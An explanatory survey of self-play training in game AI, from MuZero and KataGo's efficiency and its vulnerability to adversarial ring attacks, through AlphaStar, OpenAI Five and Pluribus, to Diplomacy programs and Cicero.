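The hypothesis that self-play needs fixed rules requires both that the learner has the rules for trying out moves and that the game follows them. MuZero removes most of the first requirement but keeps the second. Its training games still run on a program written by people, which supplies the legal moves in the current position, carries out the chosen move and determines the winner. All of its value estimates are still based on these results. Its model describes only the game that produced its training data, so if the rules changed, MuZero would need new games to learn them.

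This is still a substantial gain, because AlphaZero needs a simulator in which it can try out moves and take them back, while MuZero needs only an environment that it can act in repeatedly. Many practical problems offer such an environment but no such simulator, although few allow interaction on the scale of MuZero's training. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs just to play the training games.

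Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games. These games have one player, so this was not self-play, but they provide a score and the method needed few changes. MuZero set new records for the average and median scores across the games. A variant that re-analysed its old games with its latest network learned from a hundredth as much play and still reached a median score about seven times the human level.

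MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers averaged about 4,750 points. The rules are fixed and the computer keeps score perfectly, but a player earns the first points only after a long series of correct moves. A program that starts by moving at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from, a problem that self-play between equals avoids in Go.

### What the training costs

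AlphaZero's method was public, but few people had 5,000 TPUs to run it. Facebook's reproduction for Go, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then built KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips of the same type. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the first three totals in the table below, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives the fourth.

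| Go program | Training computation |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, first main run | about 1.4 GPU-years |
| KataGo, latest version in 2022 | at least 43 GPU-years |

Wu's figure for AlphaZero is probably too low, because it corresponds to only three days of training on 5,000 TPUs. The full 13 days come to about 178 TPU-years. TPU-years and GPU-years are roughly comparable, since Silver and colleagues considered one of their TPUs about as fast at playing as a high-end GPU of the time.

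KataGo's first run used about a fiftieth as much computation as ELF OpenGo's. To find out why, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 times as long |
| Passing information across the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
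| Mixing deep and shallow searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the training target | 1.25 times |

KataGo mixes deep and shallow searches to address a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The value benefits from many quick games because it learns from one result per game, while the policy benefits from deep searches because it learns from the search. At first, KataGo ran a 600-simulation search on a random quarter of its turns and a 100-simulation search on the rest, and it trained only on positions from the deep searches. This averages 225 simulations per turn, so with the same computation as a program that always runs 600, KataGo plays about 2.7 times as many games and gets two-thirds as many policy examples.

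Forced exploration helps the search find good moves that look bad at first. Even with added noise, AlphaZero's search may drop such a move after one poor evaluation. KataGo gives every move it tries a minimum number of simulations. After the search, it subtracts most of these extra visits so that the network doesn't learn to play the many bad moves it tried because of the noise.

The most useful technique is to train the network to predict who will control each of the 361 points at the end of the game, as well as who will win. The rules of Go settle both, and the first determines the second. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, its ownership prediction will be wrong in that corner, whereas a network trained only on the result gets no direct information about which part of the board was responsible. Wu suggests doing the same wherever an outcome breaks down into smaller parts,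 though this helps only if someone can check the parts, which is easy in Go.

Together, the six techniques account for a factor of about nine out of the fifty. Wu thinks his two-day tests underestimated their effect, and he attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. KataGo is also less general than AlphaZero because its inputs mark stones caught in ladders, long chases that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. Wu found that this kind of help "still significantly improves learning". However, KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

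Eric Jang estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the cost of a strong Go program had fallen to a few thousand dollars by 2026. Chess programs have also become cheaper to train. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one from random weights on eight graphics chips in two and a half days. It played 3.25 million games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million, and reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale based on Stockfish 13.

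Braun's program searched 100,000 times per move, which took just under five seconds, and scored 53% against a Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions. At its speed in the 2018 match, Stockfish would search that many positions in a few thousandths of a second. Without search, Braun's program was rated only about 1,700.

Braun considered tuning the program on small Go boards, which would have taken less compute, but doubted that the results would carry over to chess. AlphaZero showed that one set of settings can work for several games, but the settings needed for efficient training still seem to depend on the game.

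### The strongest engines

Training has become more efficient, but the best programs still use a lot of computation. KataGo continued to train after 2019, later with help from volunteers' computers. By 2022 it had used at least 30 times as much computation as in its first main run, and roughly as much as Wu's figure for AlphaZero. Jang says most Go players now train against KataGo, though he isn't certain that it is stronger than AlphaZero or MuZero, which DeepMind never released. Commercial programs are harder to assess. For example, Wu could find no published account of how the Chinese program Golaxy was trained.

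In chess, the closest successor to AlphaZero is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that has learned from self-play games played on volunteers' computers since 2018. Because those computers vary widely, its total computation is hard to compare with the figures above.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. They train the network on very large sets of positions, each with an engine's evaluation and the result of the game. Much of this data comes from Leela's self-play, most of the rest comes from games Stockfish played against itself, and almost none comes from human games.

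Under a strict definition, a network that learns from another program's games is not learning by self-play, but its data still comes from programs playing each other under fixed rules that determine the winner. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, and in the years after the change it usually finished ahead of Leela in the main computer championships. Chess programmers therefore adopted AlphaZero's source of training data more widely than its search.

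## How superhuman Go programs lose to simple strategies

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human Go player, and professionals and amateurs had been practising against it for three years. That year Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues built a program that beat KataGo in about 97% of games but lost to human beginners. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes a weakness that self-play had not corrected, even though Go has fixed rules and a computer can score every game exactly.

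### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

The attacking program learned in nearly the same way as KataGo, with a network, a tree search and the results of its own games. But its opponent was a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed, and the attacker trained only on its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights directly.

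AlphaZero's search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the program is playing a copy of itself. The attacker's search instead took those replies from KataGo's network, so it could find moves that work against KataGo even if a sensible player would refute them.

A network with random weights would lose every game to the full KataGo, so the attacker started against an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Finally, it faced the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

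The first successful attack exploited the end of the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, every stone still on the board at the end counts as alive. KataGo passed while a few doomed enemy stones stood inside its territory, the attacker ended the game by passing too, and KataGo lost the territory. Human players would have agreed to remove those stones, but KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by 86.

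This attacker took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo and worked only when KataGo used little or no search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. Training a new attacker against the repaired program revealed a much more serious weakness. The table gives the new attacker's results against the unrepaired KataGo.

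| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at about 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, while the attacker used 600. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, at most 14% of KataGo's total. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's total, won 94% of its games against the repaired KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

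The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies an Elo rating more than 600 points higher than KataGo's. But when the researchers let the public play the attacker on an online Go server for a month, it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, and one of the researchers, himself a novice, also beat it.

### Groups that form a ring

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point directly next to it. The attacker begins by placing a small group that looks dead in an area KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones, usually by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which is normally large enough to decide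 the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, and a player with a few months' experience might have seen how. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring the information circulates, so the network counts the same liberties several times. The researchers' tests fit this idea but do not prove it. When they changed the colour of one stone to break the ring, leaving the best move and the safety of every group unchanged, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

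More search helps only if it reaches the capture, because the same network evaluates the positions at the end of each line of play. The attacker also adapted to deeper search. In games it won against KataGo at 1,600 simulations, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 8.4 moves at 10 million simulations. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

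Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, then studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on the server, and he also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He beat Leela Zero too, and other players have since used the strategy against Tencent's FineArt and several more programs.

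### Why self-play missed it

Each training game produced a correct result, but that result corrected KataGo's evaluation only of the positions in that game. Rings of stones are rare in normal play, and self-play gives KataGo no incentive to form them. If one copy wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the other makes the same error and doesn't attack. Human opponents had exposed similar gaps in Samuel's checkers program.

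*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) notes that in two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. This happened in the stone-taking game, where the table had only seven entries and the program could visit each one many times. Go has around 10¹⁷² positions, and the 2022 KataGo had learned from about 57 million games, far too few to visit every position even once.

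In other games, self-play can go wrong even when it has explored every position. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on transitivity, the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first version always plays rock, and each new version learns the best reply to the one before. The second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before, so a rating based only on those games would keep rising, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

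The minimax strategy is to pick each of the three moves at random with equal probability, which no opponent can beat on average. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, approaches this strategy by having each new version learn the best reply to the whole record of earlier versions. In the table below, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. When two replies tie for best, the new version plays the one that the last version did not play.

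| Version | Plain self-play | Fictitious play | Record so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Most an opponent can win per game against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
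| 7 | rock | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 10 | rock | paper | 4, 3, 3 | 1/10 |

The fourth version faces a record of one rock and two papers. Against that record, scissors would win two games and lose one, while paper would win one and draw two. Both gain one point over three games, and the tie goes to scissors. The newest version always plays a single move, so it is easy to beat. A player who picks a version from the record at random before each game is safe by comparison, and after 100 versions an opponent can win only 0.01 points per game on average.

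Taken together, the plain self-play versions also use each move a third of the time, so averaging them would work here too, but only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock counted double, plain self-play would repeat the same cycle, but the safe mixture would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Fictitious play would approach that mixture.

Go doesn't require players to randomize their moves, but Go players can still form a circle. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, had argued that such circles become rarer as players of games like Go get more skilled. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against expecting this of KataGo. The argument and the result are compatible if KataGo is further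 from perfect play than its record against humans suggests, but in that case beating every human is weak evidence that a program plays almost perfectly.

KataGo's failure differs from the one in rock-paper-scissors because KataGo did not forget how to beat its old versions. None of those versions had attacked a ring of stones on purpose, so averaging over them would not have helped. Fictitious play works in rock-paper-scissors because the best reply is easy to find among three moves. In Go, self-play produces a new version that is only somewhat better than the last and far from the best reply to it. The attacker is closer to that reply, and the natural fix is to add attackers to KataGo's training.

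### Attempts at repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs by training new attackers against each repaired program.

Wu had made the first repair himself in December 2022, when he set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which an attack on a ring was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training against a network from December 2023 produced an attacker that won with a slightly different ring. Another used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu added positions from both attacks to the self-play games, and the attackers' win rates against KataGo's May 2024 network fell to 3% and 0%. The researchers then trained an older attacker against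 that network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing time used to train KataGo by then, and the attacker won most of its games.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The training data included the games from all earlier rounds, as in fictitious play. The final KataGo beat the attackers from the first eight rounds but still often lost to the ninth-round attacker and to a new attacker from outside the nine rounds.

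The third repair replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings. The researchers trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games, and a version retrained against it won far more.

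| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
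| After nine rounds | fresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14% because the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search simulations instead of 512. The transformer result is weak evidence of how much computation an attack needs, since the attacker had used nearly five times as much as its small opponent, but it makes the convolutional design unlikely to be the cause. The programs still share AlphaZero-style self-play training, which the researchers suspect is responsible, though they can't exclude a limitation of neural networks in general.

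Defending against a known attack takes little computation, so defending against enough different attacks might eventually cover the weakness. Producing those attacks is harder, and in the nine rounds it took 18 times as much computation as the defence. *ResTNet*, a 2024 program that combines the two network types, resisted a set of ring positions better than earlier designs but not completely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an attacker, for situations a trained program handles badly. It could reduce the computation needed to find attacks if it works on programs like KataGo. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

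### Strength in ordinary play

This weakness does not make KataGo a weak player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 512 simulations per move it is more than 600 Elo points above the best human, a lead that has nothing to do with rings. They know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they found it, although KataGo had been heavily used for three years. For reviewing a game or studying an opening, KataGo's judgment is still better than any person's in nearly every position that will come up.

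The comparison with people is also a little unfair to KataGo, because the attacker played about a million training games against opponents that could not learn between games. A human professional who faced such an attacker without ever changing their play might show weaknesses too, but nobody can run that experiment.

But people can survive this attack without adapting to it. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if it never loses through a mistake that an ordinary player would reliably avoid. All the programs they tested fail this standard, even when the ordinary player is an amateur. Superhuman strength against normal opponents doesn't protect a program from someone looking for its mistakes.

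The repairs also seem to reduce that strength. After the nine rounds, the defended KataGo lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired network it started from, with both searching 4,096 simulations per move. Training is limited, so practicing against rings leaves fewer games for ordinary Go. A perfect player would face no such trade-off, because it could always find a move that was both best against a normal opponent and safe against one trying to trick it.

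## StarCraft, Dota, poker and Diplomacy

KataGo's weakness appeared in Go, which has two players who both see the whole board. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied self-play to games that lack one or both of these simplifications. StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide much of the map, poker hides the opponents' cards, and poker and Diplomacy usually have more than two players. All four games still have definite rules and results that a computer can work out, so they show what else self-play needs.

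### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Both act at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

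DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people, as the original AlphaGo had. It trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. With this training alone, it ranked above 84% of human players on the game's online service.

The researchers doubted that self-play could discover good strategies without this start. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units when flying units would be better. Building flying units and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. A program that builds a few and handles them badly will lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units.

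Human games also guided AlphaStar during self-play. It was penalized when its choices drifted from the imitator's, and in some games it earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the first 20 things a player had built. The researchers measured the effect of each addition in smaller test runs, using an Elo scale on which a program that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
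|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar was rated below "Very Easy", the weakest of the game's built-in opponents in the test, which is rated 418. These tests used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and limited training, so they can't rule out that self-play from scratch would eventually succeed.

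StarCraft strategies also tend to beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play helps keep training from going around these cycles, but it wastes games on old versions that the program always beats. DeepMind instead chose each old opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the program's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number. If p is 2 and the program beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The hardest opponent gets 71% of the games and the easiest gets 1%.

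DeepMind used this rule in what it called a league, which trained 12 programs at once:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the players DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and most of the rest against old players from the league.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. When one succeeded, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the human imitator.
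- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league.

An exploiter serves much the same purpose as the program that attacked KataGo, but the main agents keep training against it and can learn to counter it. In the smaller tests, main agents training alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play scored 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and old opponents, but it forgot more. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that used old opponents.

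The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Among those of one race, the researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 with only main agents.

DeepMind then had AlphaStar play anonymously on the online service, under limits on its speed and its view of the map that a professional player had approved. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players on the European server. In its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind claimed that no earlier AI had ranked so high in a major esport while playing the full game. The final version played only 30 games with each race, and its opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions do not test whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar's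 weaknesses through repeated play.

### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Teammates have the same goal and share what they see, so in game theory each team counts as one player. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled each team member with a copy of the same network. The system used no human games and no search.

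A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, and the network makes about 20,000 decisions in it, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. A single win or loss gives little information about so many decisions, so OpenAI added rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources, and penalties for others, such as a character dying. Team members chose these rewards at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues say the rewards were important for successful training.

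These rewards served the same purpose as the piece advantage in Samuel's checkers program. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, which kept the game zero-sum. Without the subtraction, two copies could both score well by gathering resources and leaving each other alone.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It trained for 180 days over ten months, using up to 1,536 graphics chips for the learning alone. OpenAI simplified the game by limiting the program to 17 of the 117 playable characters and using hand-written rules to decide which items to buy.

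The rules of Dota 2 changed during training because its publisher kept releasing new versions. OpenAI adopted one of them eight days before its most important match. Starting again after each change would have taken too much computation, so OpenAI altered the trained network to fit the new version and continued. It did this more than 20 times, including for changes to its own program. Self-play could therefore continue as the rules changed, but less efficiently. A new network trained only on the final version used about a fifth of the computation and beat the original in over 98% of games. Part of this gain came from using the finished training program from the start.

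On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A few days later OpenAI let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly started, and without those games its win rate was about 99%. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, July 2019) reported that people had nevertheless learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota programs with experience. The paper appeared before DeepMind tested the Grandmaster version of AlphaStar. Brown and Sandholm suggested that the training methods might be responsible, because neither guaranteed a strategy that no opponent could exploit. Poker programs use a method that does guarantee such a strategy when there are two players.

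### Learning from regret

Hidden cards are a problem for AlphaZero's kind of search. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret before the second player chooses. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes the second will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of 0, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who noticed this would always play paper. The value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it, so a search cannot assign it a fixed value.

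Poker programs usually learn by regret minimisation instead. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have won so far by always choosing that action. One simple rule, regret matching, chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses each with equal probability. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this rule for Diplomacy in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*.

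A tiny version of poker shows how it works. Two players each put 4 chips in the pot. The first, the bettor, privately sees a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and may bet another 4 chips. The second, the caller, can match the bet or fold. The bettor always bets with a winning card, because betting never earns less than not betting. With a losing card, the bettor can bluff or give up. The table gives the bettor's average winnings over both cards.

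| | Caller matches the bet | Caller folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor bluffs | 0 | 4 |
| Bettor gives up | 2 | 0 |

In the first round, both players choose at random. The bettor earns 1.5 on average, but would have earned 2 by always bluffing and 1 by always giving up. The regret is therefore +0.5 for bluffing and −0.5 for giving up, so the bettor always bluffs in the second round. By the same calculation, the caller always calls. The bettor then earns 0 but would have earned 2 by giving up, so the regret for giving up rises by 2.

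| Round | Bettor bluffs | Caller calls | Regret: bluff | Regret: give up | Regret: call | Regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −3 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |

The players keep changing strategy. Once the bettor stops bluffing, calling loses chips, and by the seventh round the caller folds 80% of the time. Bluffing then becomes profitable again, so the bettor resumes it in the tenth round. But over many rounds, the players' average behaviour approaches the minimax strategies, in which the bettor bluffs with a third of losing cards and the caller calls two-thirds of bets. The bettor then wins 4/3 chips per hand on average, and neither player can do better by changing strategy.

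This happens because regret matching drives each player's average regret towards zero. Suppose that after many rounds the bettor has won an average of w chips per hand and neither player's regret exceeds 0.01 per hand. The bettor could not have averaged more than w + 0.01 with any single choice, so the caller's average strategy loses at most that much per hand on average. The caller could not have held the bettor below w − 0.01 with any single choice, so the bettor's average strategy earns at least that much on average. Both strategies are therefore within 0.02 of the best possible guarantee. Halving the error may take four times as many rounds, so reaching high accuracy can be slow.

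Programs for full-sized poker use a version called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program simulates a hand, then works out what the other actions at each decision would have earned, which it can do because it knows every player's strategy in the simulation. It keeps separate regrets for each kind of situation, and the guarantee for two players still holds.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm used this method to build Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Pluribus learned a strategy for the whole game through self-play, starting from random play and using no human games. It simplified the game by considering at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treating similar hands as identical. The self-play took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

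During play, Pluribus searched for a better strategy for its current situation. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors mistake, it assumed that each player could choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. Before acting, it also worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets would not give its cards away.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus and five professionals, it won an average of 4.8% of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game. The standard error was 2.5%, after a correction that removed some of the luck, so the win was statistically significant but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a second test, with five copies facing one professional at a time, Pluribus won 3.2% of a big blind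 per hand.

The method had no proven guarantee for six players. The two-player argument works because the caller can gain only what the bettor loses. With a third player, a strategy that limits what one opponent can win may let another opponent win the chips instead.

Players who each follow an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone, can still do badly together if they follow different ones. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a place on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. If three players choose positions on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock is an equilibrium, and so is 7, 11 and 3 o'clock. But if the second player follows the second equilibrium while the others follow the first, they end up at 12, 11 and 8, and two of them are almost side by side. This can't happen in a two-player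 zero-sum game, because one player's strategy from any equilibrium and the other player's strategy from any other also form an equilibrium.

Pluribus succeeded without a theoretical guarantee, probably because poker gives players little reason to cooperate, so it matters less which equilibrium each player has learned. It matters more in Diplomacy, where players need to cooperate.

### Diplomacy and its conventions

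In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone writes orders in private and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including one belonging to another player, but only if their orders match exactly. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their moves.

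Bakhtin and colleagues began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in one turn, and in one position they describe, random sampling would find the only moves that save Austria about once in a million tries. Their program, DORA, searched for better actions by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in actions that already seemed good. It trained from scratch, without human games or added rewards, and averaged 87% against top human players in 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. The number of possible actions alone therefore does not explain why AlphaStar needed human games.

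A program trained specifically to beat a fixed copy of DORA still won about 90% of their games. The attackers of KataGo were trained in the same way.

The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it against programs that had learned from human games. In each test, one copy of a program played six copies of another, so an average player would score one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

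| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The third and fourth rows are the clearest evidence that the programs had learned incompatible ways of playing. The two programs were trained in the same way except for the random numbers used, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Being outnumbered is not always a handicap. One SearchBot scored 49% against six copies of an older program trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play from scratch might never reach superhuman strength in the seven-player game.

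The minimax argument fails here because a minimax strategy is chosen for the worst case. Against one opponent whose gain is always your loss, the worst case is what a good opponent will try to bring about. With six opponents, the worst case is that all six attack you together, and no strategy can guarantee much against that. Good players depend on help from some of the others, and a player who trusts nobody will lose to players who form alliances.

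Allies need conventions to coordinate. Suppose two allies can attack in the north or the south, and the attack works only if both choose the same place. Two copies of a program that train together will settle on one, say the north, and succeed every time. In another run they may settle on the south. Each choice is an equilibrium, so more training gives a program no reason to change. But a program that learned the north will fail whenever its partner learned the south. With five independent choices like this, two separately trained programs would agree on all of them only once in 32 times. Humans have their own conventions, which a program cannot work out from the rules or the scoring.

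The same thing happens in cooperative games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on the card game Hanabi, in which programs trained by self-play from scratch played poorly with people. Similarly, a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

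### Training that stays close to human play

Starting from human games helps, but it isn't enough, because self-play can gradually replace the human conventions with its own. Later programs therefore kept a model of human play throughout training and charged a penalty for departing from it. Bakhtin and colleagues write a player's goal as

expected result − λ × distance from human play

where the distance is zero when the program chooses each action as often as people do, and grows as it favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the expected results stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a weight equal to its human probability multiplied by e^(expected result / λ).

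Suppose people attack in the north 90% of the time, and the expected results are 0.50 for the north and 0.52 for the south. With λ at 0.1, the program attacks in the south only 12% of the time, because the advantage is too small to outweigh the convention. If the expected result for the south were 0.80, the program would attack there 69% of the time. With λ at 0.005 and the original values, it would choose the south 86% of the time, giving little weight to its allies' habits.

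Their program, Diplodocus, assumed that λ varied among the other players, with some following human habits closely and others mostly pursuing the best result, and it used a low λ for its own moves. This let it predict its neighbours and still play better than they did. In a 200-game no-press tournament involving 62 human participants, with one program in each game, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among all players who played more than two games.

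Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played the full game, including negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two connected parts in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning system used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then chose Cicero's move. It relied on policy and value networks trained by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. A language model, trained on about 12.9 million messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

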